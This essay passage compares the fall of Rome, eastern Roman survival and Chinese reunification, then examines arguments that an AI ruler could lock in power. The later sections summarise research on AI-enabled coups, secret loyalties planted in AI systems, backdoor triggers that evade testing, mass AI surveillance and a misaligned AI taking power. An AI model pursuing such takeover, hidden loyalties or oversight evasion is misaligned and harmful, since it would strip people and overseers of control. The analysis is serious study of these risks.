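Foreign rule didn't automatically produce nationalism, however. The political scientist Adria Lawrence argues in a study of the French empire that many colonial leaders first wanted equal rights as French citizens, and turned to independence where France refused. In 1936 the Algerian politician Ferhat Abbas wrote that he had looked for an Algerian nation and not found one. That year the French government proposed full citizenship for some 20,000 Algerian Muslims, but settlers blocked even this small reform. By 1958 Abbas was leading a provisional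 Algerian government in exile. Martinique, Guadeloupe, Réunion and French Guiana became full departments of France in 1946 and are still French. Their history supports Lawrence's argument, but they also had small populations that could expect to be poorer outside France. Granting equality to millions of Algerians would have ended the settlers' dominance and given Algerians many seats in the French parliament.

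### Concealed discontent and 1989

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), the economist Timur Kuran explains how a government can suddenly lose public support even when few people have changed their minds. He argues that people who dislike a government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Each person has a threshold, the amount of visible opposition needed before he joins in.

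In an example adapted from Kuran, one of ten people will protest whatever happens. Two others will each join once they see two protesters. Six more will join at three, four, five, six, seven and eight protesters respectively, and the last person will never join. Only one person protests, so the government looks secure. Suppose one of the two people who needed to see two protesters now needs to see only one, perhaps because the police have beaten his brother. He joins the first protester, which brings in the other person who needed two, then the person who needed three, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

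Nobody can see the thresholds, so neither the government nor its opponents know how close they are to this point. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Kuran recalls that shortly before Russia's February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience he would never see the great revolution. Harsh policing can make the problem worse for a ruler by discouraging people from revealing how unpopular he is.

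*Sparks and prairie fires* appeared a few months before communist governments began to fall across Eastern Europe. In Leipzig, East Germany, about 20,000 people demonstrated on 2 October 1989, and about 70,000 a week later. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* notes that no group organised the second demonstration and that the authorities did not try to crush it. More than 100,000 came the following week. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and the communists lost a free election in March 1990.

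Kuran's theory explains the speed and the surprise better than the timing. Soviet tanks had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, but in 1989 Gorbachev kept the more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers there in their barracks. This made protest much less dangerous, which would have lowered many people's thresholds at once. In China, the army shot its way through the crowds in Beijing in June 1989, and the government survived. A cascade of protest can grow only while soldiers and police allow it. The East German government was unwilling to have its forces shoot, and even the Stasi could not save it.

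### Measuring legitimacy

Levi and colleagues distinguish the belief that one ought to obey from actual obedience, which may come from fear or habit. This distinction avoids a circular argument. Historians often say that a dynasty lasted because its subjects thought it legitimate, and then cite its long survival as evidence that they did.

Surveys can measure the belief directly. In *Legitimating beliefs*, Levi uses African data and finds that people's sense of obligation to comply with the tax authorities is linked to how effective and fair the government is. But it is hard to draw conclusions about a whole state from individual answers, and *Measuring Political Legitimacy* argues that the pioneers of such surveys failed to do so. Beliefs may also have little effect on behaviour. *Research on police legitimacy*, a review of policing studies, found only weak evidence that people's attitudes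 predict how they behave.

If Kuran is right, people living under a dictatorship may also lie to interviewers. A list experiment reduces this risk. Researchers show half their respondents a list of three politicians and ask how many they support, without asking which. The other half see the same three plus the ruler. If the averages are 1.1 and 1.9, about 80 per cent support the ruler. Timothy Frye and other political scientists tried this in Russia in early 2015 and estimated Vladimir Putin's support at roughly 80 per cent, within 10 percentage points of what people said when asked directly. The method can reveal whether people are lying about their present support, but not how quickly they would abandon a ruler who seemed to be losing.

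For older empires, researchers have to rely on behaviour, such as paying taxes when no troops are nearby or volunteering for the army. Such behaviour can mislead too. About 2.5 million Indians served in the Indian Army in the Second World War, all as volunteers, while the movement against British rule was at its height. Many needed the pay, and their British commander-in-chief, Claude Auchinleck, believed that practically every Indian officer was a nationalist.

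## Why the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern half survived and China was rebuilt

By the fourth century the Roman Empire had strong neighbours, costly frontiers, ambitious generals and frequent disputes over the throne. When the emperor Theodosius died in 395, his two sons divided it. The western half had fallen by 476, while the eastern half lasted until the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453. Both halves began with the same laws, religion and kind of army, so comparing them helps to show which causes mattered.

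The historian A. H. M. Jones argued that a cause common to both halves of the empire can't by itself explain why only one fell. His argument counts against the pagan claim in 410 that the gods were punishing Rome for becoming Christian, since the East was just as Christian. It also counts against Edward Gibbon's view that Rome's decline was the "natural and inevitable effect of immoderate greatness" (quoted in Quillette's *The Fate of Rome*, 2020), since the East was also very large and outlived the West by almost a thousand years. A shared weakness could still have contributed to the West's fall if the West faced a shock that the East did not.

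### Frontier, taxes and capital

The West had to guard the Rhine and the upper Danube, and invaders who got through could reach Gaul, Spain or Italy by land. The East's strongest neighbour was Persia. In *The Fall of Rome*, a dialogue between the historians Ward-Perkins and Heather (2005), Heather says that about a third of the empire's forces always had to face Persia after 300. In the fifth century, however, Persia had enemies of its own on the steppe and fought Constantinople only briefly.

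The East's Danube frontier was no safer than the West's frontiers. In 378 the Goths killed the eastern emperor Valens at Adrianople and destroyed much of his army. But they could not cross the narrow sea between the Balkans and Asia Minor, and Ward-Perkins thinks this saved the East. Asia Minor, Syria and Egypt went on paying taxes while invaders ravaged the Balkans. LibreTexts' *East Versus West* puts yearly revenue at roughly 270,000 pounds of gold in the East and 20,000 in the West. The gap is so wide that the western figure probably dates from after the West lost its best provinces. If so, the gap is partly a result of the collapse.

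Constantinople stood on that sea crossing. Macmillan's *Sources of Byzantine Strength* credits its survival mainly to its site and its massive walls, and the city also had large cisterns and room to grow food. The western court moved in 402 to Ravenna, where marshes protected it, but the city did not block the invaders' route to the taxpayers. The Goths sacked Rome in 410 while the emperor stayed in Ravenna.

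The East had all three advantages, so historians can't tell from two cases how much each one contributed. The halves also affected each other, and the East survived partly because some of its enemies went west. Alaric's Goths spent years in the eastern Balkans before they invaded Italy. Attila the Hun took tribute from Constantinople until a new emperor stopped paying in 450, and he attacked Gaul the next year.

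Even with these advantages, the East could have fallen. Williams and Friell, in *The Survival of the Eastern Roman Empire*, reject the idea that its survival was a more or less natural development. In 400 the Gothic general Gainas occupied Constantinople with his troops and lost control only after the townspeople turned on his men.

### Four accounts of the western fall

Heather blames outsiders. Persia's rise in the third century forced Rome to raise a larger army, which used up most of the revenue that a farming economy could spare. Contact with the empire had also led the Germanic peoples beyond the Rhine and Danube to form larger and stronger groups. The Huns then drove many of them into Roman territory in 376–380 and again in 405–408. The West lost soldiers fighting them and lost taxes from the land they ravaged or occupied, so it could afford fewer soldiers for the next war.

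Ward-Perkins agrees with much of this but puts more weight on revenue and chance. Chicago Boyz, a blog, quotes his argument that Rome's security depended on a professional army, and therefore on the prosperity of the taxpayers who funded it. In 439 the Vandals, a Germanic people, took Carthage and with it the West's richest remaining provinces. Constantinople sent a huge fleet to recover them in 468, but Vandal fire ships destroyed much of it off the African coast. World History Encyclopedia's description of Heather's book calls that fleet the West's last chance.

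Other historians, such as Adrian Goldsworthy, stress civil war. In 427 the western court sent an army against Boniface, its own general in Africa, and two years later the Vandals crossed there from Spain. Heather replies that Rome had always had civil wars, so they can't explain why it collapsed in the fifth century. His reply is only half convincing, because an old weakness does more damage when strong enemies are close enough to exploit it. Civil war also passes Jones's test, since at least six usurpers challenged the western government between 407 and 425, while none took Constantinople between 395 and 475. But invasion caused some of these revolts, because soldiers who felt unprotected chose their own emperors.

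Kyle Harper's 2017 book *The Fate of Rome* adds climate and disease to the explanation. Three pandemics, beginning in about 165, 250 and 541, spread through the empire's crowded, well-connected cities. But a 2019 review of the book in *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* points out that Harper does not make climate or disease the cause of the western fall. His main link between climate and the fall is the Huns, whom he describes as fleeing a drought on the Tibetan Plateau. However, the Huns may have been living a thousand miles or more west of the plateau.

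Harper's later work doesn't close this gap. In *Climate change, society, and pandemic disease in Roman Italy*, Zonneveld, Harper and colleagues (2024) used fossil algae from the seabed off southern Italy to reconstruct temperatures at intervals of about three years. They found marked cold phases around 160–180, 245–275 and after 530, each coinciding with a pandemic. This is useful evidence about the second, third and sixth centuries, but the West collapsed in the fifth.

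The plague of 541 could instead help explain why the eastern emperor Justinian, who had reconquered North Africa and much of Italy, failed to restore the West for long. Many historians have thought it killed a quarter to half of the Mediterranean population. But *Plagues, climate change, and the end of an empire* (Haldon, Elton and colleagues, 2018) says that Harper's account of the plague rests on little evidence and leaves out how people responded. *The Justinianic Plague* (Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2019) looked for traces of mass death in papyri, coins, inscriptions and pollen. TheScienceBreaker's *Did the Justinianic Plague kill millions of people in antiquity* reports that no trend changed when the plague arrived.

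The critics have shown that the highest estimates of the plague's death toll are poorly supported, but it is less clear that the plague was minor. Coins and papyri are limited evidence for that, because a government short of taxpayers may still mint as many coins as before, and most surviving papyri come from Egypt. *New Approaches to the 'Plague of Justinian'* objects to what it calls a concerted effort by some historians to play the plague down.

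Each account of the western fall implies something about what would have happened if a particular event had gone otherwise.

| Account | Change to history | Result that would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Outside pressure | The Huns stay on the steppe in the 370s | The West still breaks up by about 476 |
| Lost revenue | The fleet of 468 recovers Africa | The West still falls within a generation |
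| Civil war | The court does not fight Boniface in 427 | The Vandals still take Carthage by 439 |
| Climate and disease | No drought on the steppe before 370 | The Huns still move west |

Heather partly answers the first test himself. He says the Germanic peoples might have become strong enough without the Huns, given more time. His explanation is therefore structural, and the Huns mainly affected when the western empire fell. Ward-Perkins is closer to a contingent explanation. He says that in theory Britain might still be a Roman province if a few things had gone better in the fifth century.

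The counterfactual of a Roman victory in 468 requires the smallest change to events, perhaps only a different wind on the day of the battle. Victory would have returned Africa's grain and taxes to Roman control. By then, however, the Goths held much of Gaul and were expanding in Spain, and the general Ricimer was installing and removing emperors in Italy. The West would probably have lasted longer, but is unlikely to have regained its old size. Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005) criticizes both Heather and Ward-Perkins for not saying what the alternative to Rome's fall would have been.

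### How the East survived its own losses

Lost revenue did not always destroy a Roman state. The eastern empire had lost three-quarters of its territory by the middle of the seventh century, according to the library summary of *The empire that would not die* (Haldon, 2016). Arab armies had taken Syria and Egypt, two of its richest regions, but the empire lasted another eight centuries.

The government withdrew its field armies into Anatolia, where it supported them more with local supplies and land and less with cash. Its commanders often avoided pitched battles and instead attacked raiders who were returning home. deRosen (2024), reviewing Haldon's work, notes that Anatolia was close enough to Constantinople for the government to send money and troops fairly quickly. The Arabs tried to end the war by taking the capital, but their attacks of 674–678 and 717–718 both failed.

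Diplomacy was often cheaper than fighting. In 488 the emperor Zeno persuaded the Gothic leader Theoderic to take his people out of the Balkans and conquer Italy. In the 730s Leo III married his son to a princess of the Khazars, a steppe people who were fighting the Arabs in the Caucasus. The empire was also lucky that civil war broke out among the Arabs in 656, because the governor of Syria then bought a truce from Constantinople so that he could fight his rivals.

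Haldon also argues, in a passage quoted in Open Letters Monthly's *The Empire That Would Not Die*, that the state had a good chance of surviving as long as the provincial elites who led its armies and collected its taxes stayed loyal. deRosen replies that Haldon doesn't adequately prove that the emperor's influence reached these elites. In the West, Heather says, local landowners made peace with the new kings once the central government could no longer protect them. Elites in both halves may have sided with whoever could protect them, which in the East was still Constantinople.

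### Why large empire came back in China

China's Han dynasty fell in 220, and its territory was divided for most of the next three and a half centuries. The Sui dynasty reunited it in 589. Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome*, asks why nothing like Rome ever returned. He thinks its fall needs little explanation, because all empires that did not turn into nation states eventually broke up.

Scheidel measures dominance by the share of a region's people who lived under its most populous state. Rome ruled more than 80 per cent of Europe's population, and he writes that no later power ruled more than about 20 per cent. In China, one state repeatedly regained control of most of the population. He prefers population to territory because empty land can make an empire look more dominant than it was. In 1815, for example, Russia had half of Europe's land but only a quarter of its people, according to Perlego's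 extract from the book. That quarter exceeds 20 per cent, so his limit is only approximate. Scheidel admits that many early population figures are little better than guesses, but the contrast between Europe and China is large enough to hold even if the figures are badly wrong.

Scheidel's first reason is China's closeness to the steppe. Chinese farmers lived beside nomads whose mounted archers could raid almost at will, and this threat pushed the farmers to pool resources in large states. Western Europe was much farther from the steppe. Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, says that every unification of China except the Ming began in the north or northwest, near the steppe, though farming there was poorer than in the south. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, summarises a model he built with two colleagues, in which a strong threat from one direction favours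 a single empire, while weaker threats from several directions favour many states.

The role of geography is more disputed. Koyama reports that only 6 per cent of Europe lies above 1,000 metres, compared with 33 per cent of China, which counts against the popular argument that mountains divided Europe. Defenders of geographic explanations reply that China had one large, fertile plain from which a state could dominate the rest. In a computer simulation by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, this was enough to make China unite and Europe stay divided. But Turchin points out that only one of the 49 places where unification began in the simulation was near Xi'an, where it most often began in history.

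Scheidel's other main reason is taxation. In the fifth century the Northern Wei, a dynasty of steppe origin, ruled northern China and assigned land to farming households in return for taxes and labour. The Sui came to power in the same region and inherited this system. In western Europe the Roman land tax gradually disappeared. Kings rewarded their soldiers with land, so armies shrank and nobles became harder to control. Anyone who wanted to rebuild the Roman Empire would have had to create a new tax system as well as win the wars.

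Scheidel examines seven periods, from Justinian to Napoleon, when someone might have rebuilt a dominant empire in Europe, and finds no small change to events that would have produced one. The failures alone are weak evidence that none of the attempts could have succeeded, because all seven would fail about 21 per cent of the time even if each had an independent one in five chance of success. His case therefore depends on the details of each attempt, and Koyama notes that he leaves out the expedition of 468.

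China has not had the same scrutiny, and Koyama says a full study of how it could have remained fragmented has yet to appear. In 383 Fu Jian, who ruled the north, invaded the south with a much larger army and lost at the Fei River. A victory might have reunited China two centuries before the Sui did. If the Sui had also failed, historians might now be explaining why China was bound to stay divided. Turchin thinks such counterfactuals need explicit mathematical models.

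Rome fits the theory poorly because it grew up far from the steppe. Scheidel answers that Rome's conditions were very unusual. Koyama estimates that the Roman Republic had about 5 per cent of its people under arms in 225 BCE, compared with less than 1 per cent in most farming societies, and no nearby rival could match it.

China's later unifications also aren't independent cases, because each ruler could copy the institutions and ideals of earlier ones. Jacobin's *The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West* (2021) adds that different parts of the world influenced one another, which makes it harder to isolate the decisive cause. Turchin provides better evidence from outside the two main cases, finding that southern India and Southeast Asia, which were also sheltered from the steppe, lacked recurrent large empires. But Scheidel's section on the steppe relies heavily on research by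 Turchin and his colleagues, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The case for structural causes is therefore stronger in explaining why Rome never came back than in explaining why the West fell when it did. It would take a common cause or a lot of bad luck to produce seven failures over thirteen centuries, whereas a few different decisions or battles could have moved the fall of the West by decades.

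### Citizenship, examinations and what lasted

In 212 the emperor Caracalla gave Roman citizenship to nearly all free people in the empire. Cassius Dio thought Caracalla wanted the money, since citizens paid an inheritance tax. The grant put conquerors and conquered under the same law, and later rebels in the provinces usually tried to become Roman emperors instead of leaving the empire. But both halves of the empire had the same citizenship, so by Jones's rule citizenship can't explain why only one survived.

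The Sui began China's examinations for officials around 600, and the Song dynasty greatly expanded them. Clerks covered the candidates' names and recopied their papers so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting. Families spent years preparing their sons, which gave them a reason to want a working government under any dynasty. The examinations may therefore help explain why later periods of division were shorter than earlier ones. They can't have caused the reunification of 589, which came before them, and the Mongols reunited China in 1279 without holding them.

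Ward-Perkins and Heather discuss how the Roman bureaucracy had offered many jobs to men who knew a particular kind of Latin. When the western state fell, those jobs disappeared. Elite families then had much less reason to pay for that education, and a later conqueror had few trained officials to hire.

Rome and China therefore lasted in different ways. No family held the throne in Constantinople for even two centuries, but the Roman state, counted from Augustus, lasted almost 1,500 years, with a break after the Crusaders took the capital in 1204. No Chinese dynasty lasted nearly that long. Successive dynasties instead restored an institutional pattern of an emperor, a land tax and appointed officials, which began with Qin's unification in 221 BCE. Each restoration put a new family in power, so the families that had lost the throne gained nothing from the pattern's survival.

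The Qing government abolished the examinations in 1905, and the last emperor abdicated in 1912. The general Yuan Shikai tried to found a new dynasty in December 1915, but provinces rebelled and he gave up after about three months.

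## The case that an AI ruler would escape the usual causes of decline

Many rulers lost power because they died, their heirs quarrelled, or their soldiers refused to obey. An AI system doesn't age, and its operators can copy it, so some researchers think a ruler with advanced AI could stay in power far longer than any past empire lasted. The argument depends on whether the AI itself rules or only serves human rulers.

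### Two kinds of AI ruler

An AI system might hold power itself, or a person or group might rule through AI systems that do the work of soldiers, police and clerks. A person who rules this way no longer has to fear his guards, but he still ages unless medicine can prevent it, and he may change his mind. A ruling group can also split, as Chinggis Khan's grandsons did, and each member might then have an army of AI systems.

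A dictator could try to turn the second kind of rule into the first by ordering his AI systems to keep enforcing his wishes after his death. The systems would need to be able to work out what he would have wanted in situations he had never imagined.

### Storing a goal without loss

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue in detail that an institution with artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume that AGI exists, meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Such persistence would be a lock-in, meaning that some important feature of the long-term future has become very unlikely to change. They mostly discuss whether this could happen and say much less about how likely it is.

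The institution would first have to preserve its goal. Founders have struggled to control how later generations apply their instructions. When rival Mongol assemblies chose two great khans in 1260, Chinggis Khan was no longer alive to say which choice was valid. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind instead of a written rule. This could be an AI system that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders, or a digital emulation of a founder's brain, if that becomes possible. The institution could start a fresh copy whenever it needed a ruling.

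An institution that stores its data digitally can correct errors almost completely. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong before the next check. If the institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance of error falls to about 0.03 per cent. With five copies it falls to about 0.001 per cent. Modern error-correcting codes achieve similar reliability with much less duplication. Running a mind for longer creates more chances for error, but the extra hardware needed to keep the error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

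This arithmetic works only if the errors are independent. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would have to keep copies in many places. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their argument solid, and it is hard to fault because computer engineers already use the same methods.

### Agents that share the goal

The institution also needs agents who will act on the goal. Human officials have other desires, such as status and their own survival, which is why rulers face the principal-agent problem. Finnveden and colleagues think developers could eventually build AI systems that pursue an intended goal more single-mindedly than people do. Developers could test each system in many simulated crises and might be able to read its thoughts by examining its internal computations.

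This requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it. They suspect that people could solve it with enough time and effort, but they do not predict that this will happen. They think misaligned AI could end up ruling instead if people keep building more capable systems without a solution.

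A system that starts out aligned might also drift as it learns. If its goals are a separate part of its design, learning new facts need not change them. But humans seem to store their values across many habits and intuitions, and AI systems might do the same. The institution could limit the damage by frequently resetting its systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For important decisions, it could run many copies, give each a different summary of the evidence, and compare their answers. If an AI engineer had to work on one problem for years, supervisors who spent much less time on it could have to approve every new design.

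Some bad behaviour might escape every test. For example, an AI system could behave well until it saw the two prime factors of a certain enormous number. Testers could not set up this test because they could not compute the factors, but the system could instantly check any factors it was shown by multiplying them. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising systems closely whenever such an input appears, and inspecting their internal workings for hidden intentions. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices could develop AGI transparent enough for this inspection.

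As a last resort, the institution could ban philosophical inquiry or stop technological progress. Its AI systems would then meet few situations that the founders had not considered. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that an institution could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so even under complete stagnation. To last for trillions of years, it would have to leave Earth, so it could not stop technological progress too early.

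They are less certain about this step than about storing the goal. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they say they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They still think an institution could probably eliminate almost any internal drift it wanted to.

### Keeping a dominance already won

The last step concerns what Finnveden and colleagues call a dominant institution, which already has uncontested military and economic power, can produce as many reliably aligned agents as it needs, and tries to stay in control. They imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up. Their argument therefore doesn't show that an AI ruler could defeat its rivals or prevent a coalition against it.

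Such an institution would not depend on its human subjects for food, energy, soldiers or taxes, so strikes and boycotts could not bring it down. People could harm it only by attacking it, and it could watch for attacks, in the extreme case by assigning one AI system to monitor each person.

Finnveden and colleagues estimated that enough computing power to match a human brain could then be rented for about $10 an hour, or roughly $88,000 a year. Using that much to watch each of the world's eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, around six times the world's current output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 6 per cent of that output. They report that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so a hundredfold fall could take about 8 to 26 years.

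The institution might not need to watch everyone closely, because it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it or escaping into space to found a rival civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage in a highly centralised world.

They are less worried about natural disasters. They cite an estimate that these have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. An institution that faced only that risk would last a million years on average. AI systems could also survive many disasters that would kill people, since they don't need crops and could run on nuclear power while dust blocked the sun. An alien civilisation could still defeat the institution, but the researchers think contact is probably billions of years away.

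Finnveden and colleagues also call this step solid, given its assumptions. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are more confident that we should assign a probability of at least 20 per cent to such a society being feasible.

### Four past sources of instability

Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why past governments did not last, and explain how each could disappear.

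| Source of instability | Past example | Why it could disappear | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Germany's defeat in 1945 | A world government would have no foreign enemies | Enough of the world unites |
| Ageing and death | Changes of policy after Stalin and Mao | AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop human ageing | The AI systems keep their goals |
| Technological or social change | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Major inventions might run out, and a new one could not overcome a large enough lead | One side is already dominant |
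| Internal rebellion | Coups by the army or security forces | AI systems replace the people whose support the ruler needs | Solved alignment and overwhelming force |

They do not claim the list is complete. It omits the cost of holding territory, for example, although they argue that a world government could manage its own administration, since China already governs nearly a fifth of the world's people. They use the list to argue that past instability is not strong evidence that stability will remain impossible.

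This is a reasonable inference, but removing most of the causes would not be enough. The empires Ciliberti studied had about a 1 in 298 chance of ending each year. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need an annual risk of about 1 in 1.4 million, roughly 4,800 times lower. If each of the four sources had caused a quarter of past endings, removing three of them would raise the average lifespan only from 298 years to about 1,200.

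The institution wouldn't need to be this stable from the start. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could first make itself safe for a few decades, then use that time to make itself safe for a few centuries. Its founders could also put off deciding exactly which values to lock in.

They also suggest that AI could help create such an institution, because rival powers could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise between their goals and give those systems the military strength to enforce it. This would address the problem Ikenberry described, that a very strong state cannot make others believe its promises. But each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the design.

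### Would a dictator who didn't age rule much longer?

Before AI was central to the subject of lasting dictatorship, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or merely unlucky (chapter extracts published by Econlib, 2005). War destroyed Nazi Germany, but the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping began to open up China's economy after Mao's death. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan's view is that such regimes ended either through foreign defeat or because new leaders made them less totalitarian. Finnveden and colleagues report that he considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

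Caplan thinks a totalitarian state has trouble raising reliable successors while freer countries exist. If it isolates its future leaders from those countries, it risks falling dangerously behind them. If it doesn't, the future leaders see how much better people live elsewhere and may lose faith in the system. He therefore sees danger in any technology that solves the succession problem and in any movement towards world government. An AI ruler that kept its original goals would avoid the succession problem because it would need no successor.

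Caplan's argument explains the timing of changes in communist policy better than the reasons for them. A reader quoted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* asked why Stalin's successors lost their nerve, if ruthless repression could have kept them in power. Western prosperity is one possible answer. If so, Stalin's death made change possible, but some of the reasons for change came from outside the Soviet Union.

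He thought a lasting world dictatorship was "probably more likely than most people think". In the published chapter he gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He raised this to 25 per cent if the number of independent countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1 per cent if the number did not fall. These are guesses, but they show how strongly his conclusion depends on there being no foreign rivals.

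Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, report Caplan's view that Stalin would have had an 80 per cent chance of still ruling Russia if he had not aged. Their guest, Anders Sandberg, disagreed. He had used data on political leaders to model how age changes the risk of losing power, and estimated that authoritarian leaders who did not age would rule only about four years longer than the existing average of twelve years or more. He said that relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and that most lose power to the people around them. Sandberg had not yet published the full results when Finnveden and colleagues cited the estimate.

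To see why stopping ageing might make so little difference, consider an invented example in which a dictator has a 6 per cent chance each year of losing power to other people and a 2 per cent chance of losing it through age.

| Risks that remain | Annual risk | Average rule |
|---|---|---|
| Other people and age | 8% | 12.5 years |
| Other people only | 6% | About 17 years |
| Age only | 2% | 50 years |
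| Neither | 0% | No limit from these causes |

Stopping ageing adds only about four years to a dictator's rule because his colleagues usually remove him before he dies of old age. Preventing them from removing him adds much more, and a dictator who did both could rule until something else ended his regime. Sandberg's result is therefore evidence that longer life alone would not make dictatorships last, but it is much weaker evidence against a lasting AI regime, since an AI ruler might face neither risk.

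A few reigns could also be much longer without raising the average much. If nine dictators in ten gained nothing from not ageing and the tenth gained forty years, the average gain would still be only four years. Stalin might have been the tenth, since his colleagues could no longer credibly threaten him. Caplan's 80 per cent still seems high, because it implies an annual risk of only about a third of one per cent over 65 years that included the Cold War.

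### Rule without soldiers or officials who can refuse

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power and keep it. People who attempt a coup have always needed others to help them or stand aside. Governments have needed cooperation too, and East Germany's fell in 1989 when it was unwilling to have its forces shoot protesters. A ruler may no longer need the consent of soldiers and officials if AI systems can do their work.

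Suppose each person who knows about a planned coup has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If the plot needs a thousand people, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If it needs only ten, the chance is about 90 per cent. Real plotters influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but automation could greatly reduce the number of people who could refuse.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officers and civil servants with AI systems trained to obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which they would keep after the army or government adopted them. A few people could also have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The proposed safeguards include training AI systems to refuse to help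 with coups, having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems.

The argument assumes that AI can do this work and that its users can control it. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong points out that people who use AI to seize a country must trust it with the power to do so, and can't easily use humans to restrain it. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself, turning a human dictatorship into rule by an AI whose goals nobody chose.

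### More capable states, or weaker ones

AI could also change how much a government needs the consent of ordinary people. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that freedom survives in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong enough to restrain each other. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AGI could push a country out of this corridor in either direction, towards a "despotic Leviathan" that controls its people or an "absent Leviathan" that can no longer govern them.

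They expect AGI to affect government in three main ways. It could make decisions that now depend on an official's judgement, such as whether to punish someone for a minor breach of the rules. Governments could reorganise whole agencies around AI systems, and citizens could gain or lose ways of influencing their government. Their main concern is keeping societies free, rather than how long a despotic state would last.

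Cheaper surveillance could make a ruler less willing to bargain. The imaginary ruler of 100 villages gained by cutting his tax from 10 to 8 because this won over 60 villages that had been expensive to police. If AI cut the yearly cost of policing an unwilling village from 6 to 2, he would keep 820 with the higher tax but only 680 with the lower one, so he would gain by governing more harshly.

Bullock and colleagues take the opposite danger just as seriously. If private groups adopt AGI quickly, people may rely on them more than on the state, and the government may lose legitimacy and control. This argument assumes AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. Even a government with such systems might be slow to benefit from them. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed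 that the firms did not exist, but the tax department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for handling these cases.

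## The case that an AI ruler would inherit many of the causes of decline

Other states can copy a leading state's technology whether its ruler is a person or a machine, and any ruler of a large territory has to delegate and find out what is happening there. The argument for lock-in avoids these problems by assuming that an AI ruler has already beaten its rivals and can rely on its agents.

### How fast rivals catch up

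Anyone can download and run an open-weight AI model, while only the developer controls a closed one. The lag between the two is a rough measure of how quickly AI capabilities spread. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It measured the lag on each day by looking back to the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. Under a stricter test, in which the open model had to score higher, the lag was six months. Epoch AI separately found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

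Hacking ability matters more to a would-be ruler than general test scores, because a rival who can break into its systems may be able to disable or steal them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag between leading open-weight models and the best closed ones at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of that February. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.2's successor in October 2026.

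These figures may be too low. Developers do not always release their best closed models, and open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Moonshot's latest model well behind at offensive hacking.

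The lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which could be much longer if the follower lacks computing power. Still, followers have managed with far less of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese developers combined, including the maker of the GLM models.

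### Whether a short lead could be enough

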